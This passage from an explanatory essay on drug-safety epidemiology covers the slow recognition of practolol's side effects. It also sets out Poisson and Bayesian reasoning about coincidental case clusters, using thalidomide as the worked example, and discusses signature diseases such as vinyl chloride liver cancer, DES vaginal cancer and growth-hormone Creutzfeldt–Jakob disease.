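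The antibodies did not explain who would fall ill. In the comparison that measured antinuclear factor, only 10% of patients on practolol had skin or eye complications, which means many patients with the antibody must have had neither. Tissue damage can also cause antibodies to appear. The Copenhagen skin test results did not fit either of the two common types of allergic reaction that the doctors considered. According to Hansard (1976), the government and the committee were still setting up an expert panel to study the mechanism in December 1976, more than a year after ICI had restricted the drug. Doctors accepted that practolol was the cause long before anyone understood how it caused the harm, as they had with thalidomide.

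### Why it took four years

Part of the delay was unavoidable. In ten of the 12 Copenhagen patients, the first symptoms appeared only after 10 to 26 months on the drug. The bowel disease, sclerosing peritonitis, took even longer. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, reviewed all 201 cases that doctors had reported on Yellow Cards, Britain's forms for spontaneous reports, and found that the disease began on average 201 weeks, or nearly four years, after the patient started practolol. A patient who started the drug in its first month on sale and fell ill after the average interval would have done so in the spring of 1974, only months before the *Lancet* report.

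The longest interval was 606 weeks, or more than eleven years, so that patient must have fallen ill long after the tablets left the market. A surgeon who asked only about current medicines would not have learned that such a patient had taken practolol.

The rash was in the medical literature by 1972, so the slow onset explains only part of the delay. Many other causes of the rash were more common, and doctors treated patients for those. Three of the Copenhagen patients had had psoriasis for 20 years or more, so its worsening did not seem to need a new explanation. Two of them received more methotrexate, a powerful drug for severe psoriasis, but it had no effect until they stopped practolol. One patient kept taking practolol for two years after the skin trouble began.

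Specialisation also made the syndrome harder to recognise. A skin clinic saw an unusual rash, an eye clinic saw a dry eye and a surgeon saw a blocked bowel, while the doctor who prescribed the practolol was mainly interested in the heart. Each saw one part of a pattern that was remarkable only as a whole. A family doctor might have seen all the parts, but probably in very few patients. When the Copenhagen team, which included both skin specialists and physicians, asked about other organs, seven of the 12 patients complained of dry or painful eyes.

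The trials before launch might have given an earlier clue. Skegg and Doll (1977), in *The case for recording events in clinical trials*, examined the results ICI had published for 2,100 patients. Of these, 900 had taken practolol by mouth, 223 of them for six months to two years. The doctors had recorded seven rashes and no eye complaints. By the rule of three, no eye complaints in 900 patients would suggest a true rate of at most 1 in 300. If skin and eye complications affected 10% of users, about 22 of the 223 longer-term patients should have developed them, although some may not have taken the drug for long enough.

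Skegg and Doll blamed the custom of reporting only suspected reactions and did not suspect concealment. If a patient in a blood pressure trial mentioned sore eyes, the trial doctor might suggest seeing the family doctor, and the complaint would never reach the trial's records. Skegg and Doll proposed recording every adverse event, even a broken leg, in both treated patients and controls, so that comparing the groups could reveal unsuspected links. An American hospital programme had already found one this way. About a quarter of 105 patients given the diuretic ethacrynic acid by injection had bled from the stomach or bowel, several times the rate in other patients, and none of their doctors had blamed the drug.

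### The trial of 3,038 patients

While the reports were accumulating, an international trial was testing whether practolol prevented deaths after a heart attack. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) states that 3,038 patients entered the trial one to four weeks after their heart attack. Neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug. The investigators had planned to treat 4,000 people for at least a year, but stopped early because doctors elsewhere had reported eye, skin and bowel reactions.

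The trial was unlikely to detect the bowel disease itself. A minister estimated practolol sales at about 250,000 patient-years, the equivalent of 250,000 people taking it for a year. With 201 reported cases of sclerosing peritonitis, that is about one case per 1,250 patient-years. If half the trial's patients took practolol for a year, about one case would be expected. Unreported cases would raise this figure, and the four-year average delay would lower it. Even the planned 4,000 patients would hardly have helped, since a single blocked bowel among 2,000 people would look like chance.

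The trial found that significantly more patients on practolol had to stop treatment because of suspected adverse reactions. It also measured the drug's benefit, which no collection of case reports could do. Overall deaths and sudden deaths were both significantly lower in the practolol group. The investigators thought the benefit came from beta-blockade rather than from anything special about practolol, so they recommended using a different beta-blocker.

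### Restriction and withdrawal

ICI's first letter and a second in October 1974 each prompted doctors to report more cases, and the committee received 460 reports that year. The committee sent its own warning to all doctors in January 1975. The minister defended this pace by saying that heart patients could come to harm if they stopped a beta-blocker suddenly. But Abraham and Davis (2006) argue in *Testing times* that British regulators trusted the promised benefits of new drugs, were slow to issue warnings and wanted certainty before they would withdraw a product.

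Practolol saved lives, and some patients with asthma could not safely switch to the older drug. The risk of stopping suddenly was a reason to change patients' treatment gradually, but it didn't justify starting new patients on practolol when other drugs could replace it.

On 30 July 1975 ICI restricted the drug, and by 1 October only hospitals could use it, for emergency treatment of certain abnormal heart rhythms. Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, dates the withdrawal of all oral forms to September 1976, while Mann dates the drug's withdrawal to December 1975. Despite the restriction, a constituent of Tierney's said he had collected practolol from his chemist until June 1976, mostly on prescriptions he renewed by telephone.

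Reports kept growing after practolol left the market. By November 1978 the committee had 2,185, according to Hansard (1978), including about 1,130 that mentioned eye damage, 1,256 skin reactions, 309 deafness and 197 sclerosing peritonitis. Including a fifth category for other illnesses, the average was about 1.6 conditions per patient. Most of the reactions dated from 1974 or earlier, so many of the later reports concerned old illnesses that someone had only recently connected with the drug. Tierney had found six more cases in his constituency after one newspaper article. Doctors were much quicker to report reactions to benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that left the market in 1982.

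By February 1981 there were about 2,450 reports, 40 of which referred to deaths (Hansard, 1981). The minister warned that some of these events were coincidental and that doctors had probably missed others. Skin and eye disease of this kind can arise without any drug, so it could still be hard to tell whether practolol had harmed a particular patient, even though nobody now doubted that it caused the syndrome. ICI had set up a compensation scheme in 1975 without accepting legal liability. By July 1980 it had received over 2,600 claims and settled some 1,300. It had rejected more than 1,000 because the medical evidence did not show permanent injury from practolol.

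## How few cases are too many to be a coincidence?

McBride and the specialists who suspected practolol relied on their sense of what was normal. A short calculation can check that sense by comparing the number of cases doctors saw with the number expected if the drug were harmless.

### Expected and observed

The number of coincidental reports to expect from a harmless drug, written λ (lambda), is

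λ = people exposed × background rate × time window × share of cases reported.

Take the invented migraine tablet again, with 100,000 users and a background rate of 1 in 5,000 a year. If doctors report 10% of cases, then in one month

λ = 100,000 × 1/5,000 × 1/12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17,

or one coincidental report every six months. The regulator received three in a single month. Actual counts vary around their average, however, and if the cases are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson distribution describes how much. The probability of n or more reports is

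P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(n−1)/(n−1)!),

where n! means n × (n−1) × … × 1. For three or more reports of deafness, P is about 1 in 1,500.

When λ is well below 1, the formula is roughly λⁿ/n!. With three reports, P therefore depends on the cube of λ, so a tenfold error in the background rate makes P wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand. The formula also fails if one case makes another more likely, as with an infection that passes between patients.

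### How many reports a regulator needs

Bégaud, Moride and colleagues (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, used the Poisson distribution to find the largest number of reports that could plausibly be coincidental. Their method needs the background risk, the number of patients treated and the share of cases that doctors report. In most situations after a drug goes on sale, that number was between one and three. For very rare events such as toxic epidermal necrolysis or agranulocytosis (a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight infection), Bégaud and colleagues considered more than three reports a strong warning that called for further investigation.

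A worked example gives similar numbers. Toxic epidermal necrolysis and its milder form, Stevens–Johnson syndrome, together affect about 6.5 people per million each year, according to *Incidences of AEs of real world interest and limitations on proof*, a page from INHN, a network of historians of psychiatric drugs. If doctors report 10% of cases and the drug causes none of them, the chances of receiving various numbers of reports are as follows.

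| Patient-years on the drug | Expected reports (λ) | 1 or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.065 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.004% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 0.65 | 48% | 14% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 million | 6.5 | over 99% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

Four reports would be very hard to attribute to chance if a drug had a million patient-years of use, but fewer than expected by chance if it had ten million. The table probably overstates the role of coincidence, because most cases of this disease have an outside cause. INHN points out that the background rate might be close to zero in people who took no drugs.

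For more common events, even hundreds of reports may do little to establish a cause. *Hepatitis B vaccination and central demyelination* analysed 624 reports of damage to the insulation of nerves after vaccination. It found that the number of reports sometimes came close to the ordinary rate of multiple sclerosis, and left the nature of the link unclear.

Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, studied the opposite problem, the chance that reports will reveal a real harm. They varied the reporting rate, the strength of the association between drug and event, the background incidence and the number of patients treated. The chances of receiving even one report and of being able to rule out coincidence were both generally low. They inferred that when spontaneous reports identify a new risk, the association must be strong.

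The first row of the table shows why. Suppose the regulator acts on two reports. If the drug doubles the risk, λ rises to 0.13 and the chance of two or more reports is still below 1%. If the drug multiplies the risk by 50, λ is 3.25 and the chance is 84%. The regulator will therefore miss most weak harms of this kind and detect most strong ones. But about two in every 1,000 harmless drugs would produce two or more reports, so a regulator who watches thousands of drugs for dozens of events will get many false alarms.

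### McBride's cluster

McBride's hospital delivered 4,000 babies a year, or about 385 in the five weeks between the first affected birth and the third. Lenz estimated the rate before thalidomide at one deformed baby in 50,000. At that rate, the expected number of cases in 385 births (λ) is 385 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0077, and the probability of three or more is about 1 in 13 million.

The result is very different with another background rate. In McBride's later comparison, 0.24% of the unexposed babies had skeletal limb defects. At that rate λ is 0.93, and the probability of three or more cases in five weeks is about 1 in 15, so a hospital of that size would have such a run fairly often.

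The rates differ so much because the Sydney figure covers all skeletal limb defects, presumably including many mild ones. Three babies with hands growing close to the shoulders would be remarkable even though three with some limb abnormality would not. Whether the cases look like a coincidence therefore depends on how narrowly the assessor defines the defect. Phocomelia was the right category because it was what McBride had noticed.

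Lenz's rate is uncertain, because The Press reported it in 1962 without defining "deformed". If phocomelia was ten times as common as Lenz thought, the probability of the cluster rises to about 1 in 14,000. McBride had seen no earlier case in seven years at the hospital, which delivered some 28,000 babies in that time. If he would have heard of every case, the rule of three puts the rate at no more than about 1 in 9,300, and the probability of the cluster at no more than about 1 in 88,000.

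### Choosing the defect and the dates afterwards

McBride chose to count phocomelia, and to count it over the five weeks from 4 May, after seeing the births. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because almost any group of cases looks rare if the definition fits it closely enough. "Phocomelia of both arms with a blocked bowel", a definition fitted to the first baby, would have been rarer still.

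One remedy is to use the early cases to define the category and count only the later ones. If the first baby defines it, the chance of two more in the next five weeks was about 1 in 34,000. But McBride may have settled on the defect only after the second birth, on 24 May, in which case the chance of a third within 15 days was about 1 in 300. That is still unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against coincidence than 1 in 13 million.

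The chance that a cluster will appear somewhere by coincidence also depends on how many hospitals are watching. Suppose 2,000 hospitals of the same size each watch for 50 equally rare defects over 100 months. That makes ten million combinations of hospital, month and defect. If each has a 1-in-13-million chance of producing a cluster like McBride's, the expected number of clusters is about 0.8, and there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one hospital will see one. Its doctors may write to a journal, but the other hospitals will have nothing to report, so readers will hear only of the cluster. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity.

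*Sirenomelia*, a study of a birth defect in which the baby has a single lower limb, shows how hard this is to judge. Registries in Europe recorded 97 cases among 9.6 million births between 1998 and 2016, or about one in 100,000. Wales recorded 17 cases, the number expected in 1.7 million births at that rate. Five of the 24 regions had significantly high rates and one had a significantly low rate. If every region had the same true rate, the usual 5% test would wrongly pick out about one region in 24, so chance alone is a poor explanation for all six. But the investigators cautioned that the numbers were small, and they found no common factor in the records of the Welsh cases.

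The evidence against thalidomide did not depend on a single cluster, because German doctors were also seeing the same defect. If a cluster at one hospital were due to chance, there would be no reason to expect the same defect to become common in another country.

### What the mothers had in common

Even a tiny Poisson probability shows only that the Sydney cases were probably not due to chance. The three births would have been just as improbable by chance if radiation from the reactor south of the city had caused the defects. The mothers' shared exposure to thalidomide pointed to the drug as the cause.

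If a fraction q of comparable women take a harmless drug, the probability that all three mothers of affected babies took it by coincidence is q³. At the rate among Weicker's control mothers, two in 90, that probability is about 1 in 91,000. But the three Sydney mothers were all patients of an obstetrician who prescribed thalidomide for nausea. If half of his patients took it, the probability is 1 in 8.

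The three women would also have had other things in common. If McBride had considered 20 possible exposures, each affecting 10% of women, the probability that all three shared at least one by coincidence would have been about 2%. As with the choice of defect, a match would be weaker evidence if he had considered more exposures.

Bayes' rule shows how to combine this evidence with what an assessor already believed:

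posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability that the drug caused the harm divided by the probability that it did not, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the drug was the cause, divided by its probability if the drug was harmless. If thalidomide caused all three defects, all three mothers must have taken it, so the likelihood ratio for the shared exposure is 1/q³, where q is the probability that a mother took the drug if it was harmless.

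Suppose an assessor starts with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that thalidomide causes limb defects. If 10% of comparable women took it, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 and the posterior odds are even. If only two in 90 took it, the posterior odds rise to about 91 to 1 that the drug is the cause. If half took it, the odds are 8 to 1,000.

People who agree about the cases can still disagree about the drug, because they start from different prior odds. Distillers' sales manager, who thought McBride's theory preposterous, had very low prior odds. McBride's were higher because he had read about aminopterin and nerve damage. Prior odds should also account for multiplicity, the number of suspects being considered. An assessor with 1,000 equally plausible suspects can give each only about one chance in 1,000.

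The Poisson result of 1 in 13 million is the chance of seeing three or more cases if nothing unusual was happening. It is often misread as the probability that the drug was not responsible. To calculate the probability that thalidomide was responsible, an assessor also needs the prior odds and the chance of the same evidence under each rival explanation.

### How many of the cases were due to the drug

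Once doctors have a comparison group, they can also estimate what share of the exposed cases the drug caused. Let RR be the relative risk, meaning the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people. If the unexposed risk is b, the exposed risk is RR × b, of which b would have occurred anyway. The share due to the exposure is therefore

(RR × b − b) ÷ (RR × b) = (RR − 1)/RR.

In McBride's data, 14 of 41 babies exposed to thalidomide had skeletal limb defects (34.1%), against 52 of 21,485 others (0.242%). The relative risk is about 141, which means the drug caused about 140 of every 141 such defects among exposed babies, or 99.3%. A doctor treating any one of the 14 affected babies could be almost certain, without further evidence, that the drug was the cause. If the relative risk had been 2, the drug would have caused only half of the cases among exposed babies, and at 1.2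 only one in six. A drug can therefore be a proven cause of a common illness even when nobody can tell which patients it harmed.

Some of the other mothers may have taken thalidomide from another doctor or in a combined remedy, which would make the estimated ratio of 141 too low. McBride may also have examined the exposed babies more closely than the others, which would make it too high. But that would have had to exaggerate the ratio 70-fold for the true share to be as low as a half.

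The formula counts only cases that would not otherwise have happened. If a baby would have had a mild limb defect anyway and thalidomide made it severe, the formula leaves that harm out. It also gives an average probability for the group, and the probability in a particular case can be higher or lower. For example, thalidomide is much less likely to have caused a baby's limb defect if the mother took her only tablet on day 90 of pregnancy than if she took it on day 40.

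### When doctors report too few cases or too many

McBride could count every affected baby he delivered and every exposed mother he found. Regulators usually know neither number, and the share of cases that doctors report is the least certain number in the formula for λ. *Spontaneous Reporting System Modelling for the Evaluation of Automatic Signal Generation Methods* treats reporting as a Poisson process and describes the reporting probability as having no known numerical value. Its simulations base that probability on published descriptions and expert opinion.

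A cautious assessor can assume that doctors report every case. This makes λ as large as possible, so a count that is still surprising is good evidence of an excess, but real harms may not stand out. Hammad and colleagues suggest calculating first with the firmly diagnosed cases, then with all cases, and then with all cases multiplied by up to ten to allow for under-reporting.

An assessor should correct for underreporting by lowering the expected number of reports, λ, rather than by scaling up the reports received. Suppose there are three reports in a million patient-years on the drug in the table. If the assessor assumes that 10% of cases are reported, λ is 0.65 and the probability of three or more reports by chance is 2.8%. If she instead multiplies the reports by ten, she compares 30 cases with an expected 6.5 and gets a probability of less than 1 in 50 billion. Both calculations assume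 the same reporting rate, but the second is misleading because she treats 27 cases that nobody has seen as if someone had counted them.

Publicity has the opposite effect, because it prompts doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a notoriety effect, in which reports of a newly identified reaction increase, and a Weber effect, in which reports about a drug rise just after launch and then fall. In the example with a million patient-years, the probability of four or more reports is 0.4% if doctors report 10% of cases. If a newspaper story has raised the reporting rate to 50%, λ is 3.25 and the probability is 41%. An assessor who didn't know about the story would still assume 10% and could raise a false alarm.

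Doctors can also blame a drug for events it did not cause. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* cites a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, in which investigators who did not know what each patient was taking judged five deaths to be related to the treatment. Three of the five patients were on placebo.

Shared exposure among spontaneous reports is not evidence that a drug caused harm. Doctors report these cases because the patient took the drug, so every patient in the file will have taken it, whether or not it did any harm. The q³ calculation works only if someone collected the cases without regard to the drug, as McBride did when he noticed the babies before he read the case notes.

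Under-reporting doesn't distort the relative risk if doctors miss the same proportion of exposed and unexposed cases, but otherwise the relative risk can mislead badly. In *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert-Bitter, Bégaud and colleagues warn that under-reporting can undermine comparisons between two drugs, especially when its extent may differ between them. Suppose one drug causes 20 cases and doctors report 30% of them, while another causes 40 cases and doctors report 10%. The regulator receives six reports about the safer drug and four about the more dangerous one.

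Reports can still set limits on a risk without giving its size. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014) propose a model for this in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*. In the simplest version, the risk is at least the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of people exposed. The practolol figure of one case of sclerosing peritonitis per 1,250 patient-years is a minimum of this kind, if the drug caused all the reported cases.

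### Effects too large for bias to explain

Chance is only one alternative explanation. A comparison without random assignment can also mislead through confounding, when the people who took the drug differ from those who did not. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues argued in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007) that some effects are too large for confounding to explain. They wrote about the benefits of treatments and compared a treatment's effect (the signal) with what would have happened without it (the noise).

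Their simplest example is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of ten seconds in which nothing happened. Glasziou and colleagues counted this as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, and calculated a rate ratio of

1 ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440.

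They admitted that this was probably an overestimate, since doctors tend to report successes. The technique worked for 15 of 19 children in the one published series they found, and they thought this was enough to recommend it without a randomised trial.

Glasziou and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an effect is probably real if the probability of getting the result by chance is below 0.01 and the rate ratio is above 10. They chose 10 because simulations showed that confounding could generally produce ratios beyond 5 to 10 only if the confounding factor had an implausibly strong link to both the treatment and the outcome. Non-randomised studies had wrongly made hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene look beneficial, but with ratios of only about 2. Glasziou and colleagues called the threshold a matter of judgement and wanted further research on it.

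The later evidence on thalidomide easily meets this standard. McBride's ratio was 141, and Weicker's odds ratio was 94. The evidence on ethacrynic acid does not meet it, because hospital patients who received the drug by injection bled only several times as often as the others and may have been more seriously ill.

The rule is hard to apply to harms. The bead was stuck until the treatment moved it, so the child's condition before treatment served as the comparison. A birth defect or a rare skin reaction happens once, if at all, so a doctor has to estimate the background rate from other people. Glasziou and colleagues themselves put possible future events, such as strokes, at the least predictable end of their scale.

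A drug can also have a very high rate ratio because patients take it for the first symptoms of the disease. Many patients take painkillers for headaches in the weeks before doctors diagnose a brain tumour, so new users of painkillers may well have more than ten times the usual rate of newly diagnosed tumours. The painkillers did not cause the tumours, but neither part of the rule would show that. An assessor would have to check whether the illness began before the patient took the drug.

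The rule also doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. McBride saw three cases in 385 births after none in about 28,000. With the same half-case correction, his rate ratio is about 440, and the probability of seeing such a cluster by chance is far below 0.01. But among ten million combinations of hospital, month and defect, a hospital with three chance cases after seven years without one would pass the test just as easily.

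## Which diseases point to a single cause by their rarity?

A signature disease is one so rare without a particular exposure that finding it points to that exposure. Phocomelia was nearly a signature disease of thalidomide, since very few babies had it for any other reason. Whether a disease qualifies depends on its background rate and how many other causes it has.

Suppose an exposure causes one extra case of a disease a year for every 10,000 people exposed. If the background rate is one in a million a year, exposed people have 101 times the usual risk, and the exposure causes 99% of the cases among them. If the background rate is one in 1,000, the same exposure raises the risk by only 10% and causes 9% of the cases. The exposure harms as many people either way, but a doctor could detect the harm from a few patients only when the disease is rare.

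A patient exposed to the suspected cause of a disease may also have been exposed to another cause. If doctors know all the other causes, they can ask about each and rule it out. If some are unknown, doubt remains. If the disease has no other cause, its background rate is zero, so a single correct diagnosis shows that the patient was exposed to the suspected cause.

### Four liver cancers at one factory

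Manufacturers make the plastic PVC by linking molecules of vinyl chloride, a gas, in large vats. Until the late 1960s, workers at a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky, climbed into the vats to chip off hardened plastic, which released trapped gas. The plant physician, John Creech, and the company's medical director, Maurice Johnson, noticed that men from the same department had developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels. Their short report, *Angiosarcoma of liver in the manufacture of polyvinyl chloride* (1974), described three patients.

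CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) reported a fourth case. Doctors diagnosed all four between September 1967 and December 1973, among workers in a section that employed about 270 people. The United States had about 25 cases a year. At that rate, 270 people would have one case roughly every 30,000 years. The section had employed more than 270 people over the decades, and middle-aged men may have a higher rate than the general population, but even if these factors raised the expected number of cases a hundredfold, there would be only one every 300 years.

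Doctors already knew two other causes, arsenic and thorium dioxide. Thorium dioxide was an X-ray contrast medium in wide use from the late 1920s to the mid-1950s. It is radioactive and stays in the body for life, mostly in the liver, so tumours can appear 15 to 25 or more years after exposure, according to *Angiosarcoma of the Liver* (2019). None of the four men had a history of exposure to either, so their work was the likely cause, but the plant used many chemicals.

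*Hepatic Disease Among Workers at a Vinyl Chloride Polymerization Plant* (Falk, Creech and colleagues, 1974) reported a total of seven angiosarcomas and four cases of non-cancerous liver disease among the PVC workers. The 11 men had spent 187 of their combined 208 years at the plant in four buildings, which employed 160 people in 1973, while the rest of the plant employed about 950. All four buildings used vinyl chloride, but they made different plastics with different additives, and some of the patients had not worked in all four, so an additive used in only one building was an unlikely cause.

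The cleaners who went into the vats probably had the heaviest exposure. Six of the 11 patients had spent at least 20 months in that job, and doctors diagnosed them on average 15.1 years after they started at the plant. For the five who had spent nine months or less in it, the average was 23.5 years. The groups are small, but if the gas was responsible, one would expect a shorter delay after heavier exposure.

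One of the seven cancer patients had sprayed arsenic insecticides on his family's farm between the ages of six and 15. His case is therefore weaker evidence than the others that vinyl chloride can cause the cancer. Even after the other six cases had established that it can, nobody could be sure whether vinyl chloride or arsenic had caused his.

According to Falk and Carter, an Italian team reported in 1971 that vinyl chloride gave rats tumours of the skin, lungs and bones, but most experts accepted it as a cause of cancer only in early 1974, after the three Louisville cases were announced. The rats had breathed 30,000 parts per million for a year, 60 times the American workplace limit of 500, and had developed tumours in different organs from the Louisville men. The men had an extremely rare cancer after exposures that occurred in factories.

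The wider search confirmed the link. Heath, Falk and Creech (1975), in *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*, counted 13 cases in four American plants, at least 400 times the expected number. At 400 times the expected number, the exposure accounts for 99.75% of the workers' cases.

In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed cutting the workplace limit for vinyl chloride from 500 parts per million to 1. An industry study estimated the cost at more than $25 billion, but within the year a manufacturer had developed a closed process that almost eliminated exposure. The industry challenged the standard in court and lost (Environmental Law Reporter, *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*). In a 1997 CDC editorial note, the physician Philip Landrigan wrote that the new limit had virtually eliminated new cases among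 these workers.

### Known diseases at the wrong age

Angiosarcoma of the liver is rare in everyone. A more common disease can also point to a single cause if it appears in the kind of person who hardly ever gets it.

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to try to prevent miscarriage. An estimated 500,000 to two million American women took it. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital saw eight patients aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer of glandular tissue. Doctors at the hospital had never diagnosed it in anyone that young. Most vaginal cancers occur around or after the menopause, so eight elderly patients would have aroused much less suspicion. According to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer published the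 first work connecting the cancer with DES in 1971.

Herbst then collected cases from elsewhere. Herbst (1972) reports the pregnancy histories of 66 patients' mothers. Forty-nine had taken DES or a related drug, nine had taken an unidentified drug because of bleeding or an earlier miscarriage, and eight had apparently taken no such drug. So at least 74% of the mothers, and perhaps 88%, had taken DES or a related drug. The United States had about 100 million births between 1946 and 1971, so even two million exposed pregnancies would be only 2% of the total.

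That contrast probably exaggerates the link somewhat, because once the 1971 paper was out, doctors had more reason to report a case if the patient had been exposed. But this could not easily account for the difference between 2% and 74%. The bleeding that led doctors to prescribe DES is also a poor explanation, because women had bled in pregnancy long before anyone prescribed it, and their daughters did not develop this cancer in noticeable numbers. Many patients also had glandular tissue in the vagina, where it does not belong, or ridges across the vagina or cervix. Herbst read these as signs of abnormal development before birth, when the drug would have reached them. Doses and lengths of treatment varied widely, so the histories gave little help on how much of the drug was dangerous. He recommended screening exposed girls after puberty, because many patients had no symptoms and the usual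 cell smear was unreliable.

Age mattered even more with growth hormone. From 1963 an American government programme treated children who were not growing with hormone extracted from dead people's pituitary glands. Three of these patients later died of a rapidly progressive brain disease, and CDC's *Fatal Degenerative Neurologic Disease in Patients Who Received Pituitary-Derived Human Growth Hormone* described them in 1985. They were 20, 22 and 34 years old. Autopsies on the two younger men showed Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, in which the brain becomes spongy. The third man had no autopsy.

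The disease affects about one person in a million each year, and most patients are over 50. CDC estimated at the time that the programme had treated about 10,000 people, but NIDDK's *National Hormone & Pituitary Program (NHPP)* now gives the number as nearly 7,700. If all 10,000 had been at average risk for the whole 22 years, the expected number of cases would have been 0.22, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 660. But they were children and young adults, and few had been in the programme from the start, so the real expected number was far smaller.

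CDC also had good reason to believe that the hormone could carry the disease. Chimpanzees inoculated with patients' brain tissue had developed a similar illness, and doctors had already reported human cases after a cornea graft and after the use of reused brain electrodes. Ordinary sterilisation did not reliably destroy the infectious agent. Each batch of hormone came from about 16,000 glands. The disease kills about one person in a million each year, and roughly nine Americans in 1,000 die each year from all causes, so it accounts for about one death in 9,000. Unless the collectors excluded its victims, a typical batch would have contained one or two glands from people who had died of it.

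The treatment records fitted this explanation only loosely. The first patient shared several hormone lots with the second and one with the third, but no lot had gone to all three. If contaminated glands were the source, more than one batch must have carried the agent, which the arithmetic makes quite likely. CDC concluded that the three cases strongly suggested that the hormone might have transmitted the disease. *Iatrogenic transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* reports that authorities in the United States and Britain had stopped distributing the hormone in early 1985, without waiting for a study.

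*Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in pituitary growth hormone recipients in the United States* (1991) later followed up 6,284 recipients and found seven confirmed cases, or about one in 900. One of the seven had died before symptoms appeared. The other six first lost their balance and coordination, whereas patients who develop the disease spontaneously usually begin with mental changes. The three men in the 1985 report had also first had trouble walking, so both their age and their early symptoms set them apart from ordinary cases.

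Newsweek has since reported that five recipients of the hormone may have acquired Alzheimer's disease from it. Alzheimer's is among the most common brain diseases of old age, so five cases in elderly people would be weak evidence that the hormone caused them. The strength of the evidence depends on how young the patients were when they fell ill and whether the disease had another cause, such as an inherited mutation.

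### When the disease appears after the exposure ends

The Louisville plant opened in 1942. The first of its workers known to have angiosarcoma died in 1964, and nobody connected the cancer with the work for another ten years. Heath and colleagues found an average of 20.3 years between a worker's first job with vinyl chloride and the diagnosis, so the plant could have run for two decades before a typical case appeared. During that time, the absence of cases would have looked like evidence that the work was safe.

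By the time a patient falls ill, the exposure may be long over. The three growth hormone recipients became ill about four, six and 14 years after their last injections. The patients with vaginal cancer had never taken DES themselves, so their doctors had to ask what their mothers had taken during pregnancy some 20 years earlier. Stopping the exposure doesn't help to identify the cause, because cases continue to appear. Live Science's *Cases of Fatal Brain Disease Showing Up Decades After Infection* reports 22 new British cases of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease between 2003 and 2014 among people who had received growth hormone as children, some up to 40 years after exposure.

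A rare disease is easier to trace to its cause across such a gap than a common one. If the Louisville men had developed ordinary lung cancer 20 years after starting work, their doctors would probably have blamed smoking or chance. Doctors may still miss a rare disease. Falk and colleagues report that three of the seven liver cancers were found only at autopsy, although surgeons had taken samples from the men's livers while they were alive. One man first bled from the gut more than nine years before he died, and his doctors diagnosed cirrhosis.

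Early counts will therefore usually be too low, and far more people may already have been harmed than have become ill. If authorities had waited in 1985 for a precise estimate of the risk, they would have kept exposing children to a fatal infection for years.

### Signatures with other causes

Mesothelioma, a cancer usually found in the lining of the chest, kills more than 2,000 Americans a year. It is far more common than angiosarcoma of the liver, but it can still point strongly to asbestos, because the inference depends on how rare the disease is in people without the exposure. Lawyers have long called it a signature disease of asbestos. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (2026), a post on a legal blog, describes that view as discredited and cites research on families with inherited mutations in a gene called BAP1. The mutations show that asbestos is not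 the only factor, but they don't show that it causes only a minority of cases, and a carrier may also have breathed asbestos. A shipyard worker's mesothelioma is still very probably due to asbestos, but a doctor should not assume that a patient with no known exposure was exposed.

Asbestosis is defined as lung scarring caused by asbestos, so it can have no other cause. But the scars often look the same as those of other lung diseases, some of which have no known cause. A doctor who diagnoses asbestosis has already decided that asbestos caused the scarring, so the diagnosis is not independent evidence of the cause. The blog's author points out that even asbestos fibres in a tissue sample may be a coincidence.

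Doctors may also diagnose a rare disease more readily in people they know were exposed. *Development of clear cell adenocarcinoma in DES-exposed offspring under observation* (Kaufman, Korhonen and colleagues) describes two women, aged 22 and 23, whose doctors were already monitoring them because of their exposure to DES. In both cases, the doctors suspected cancer after feeling a small nodule. An unexposed woman with the same nodule might have gone undiagnosed for some time, and comparing exposed with unexposed women would then make DES look more dangerous than it is. Since this kind of cancer would normally be diagnosed eventually, the bias should affect when it is diagnosed more than how often.

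The company partly checked for this bias at the Louisville plant by examining all current employees, including those who did not work with PVC. It found two more angiosarcomas, both in PVC workers, one of whom had no symptoms. If better detection had produced the cluster, some of the new cases should have come from the rest of the workforce, which was several times larger.

Requests for further reports can create a stronger bias. In 1985 CDC asked doctors to report patients under 40 with dementing diseases who might have received growth hormone. This was a sensible way to find more victims, but, as with spontaneous reports, the exposure shared by patients found this way would not be evidence of the cause. The original three cases, compared with the number of people treated, are much better evidence.

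### From the group to the plaintiff

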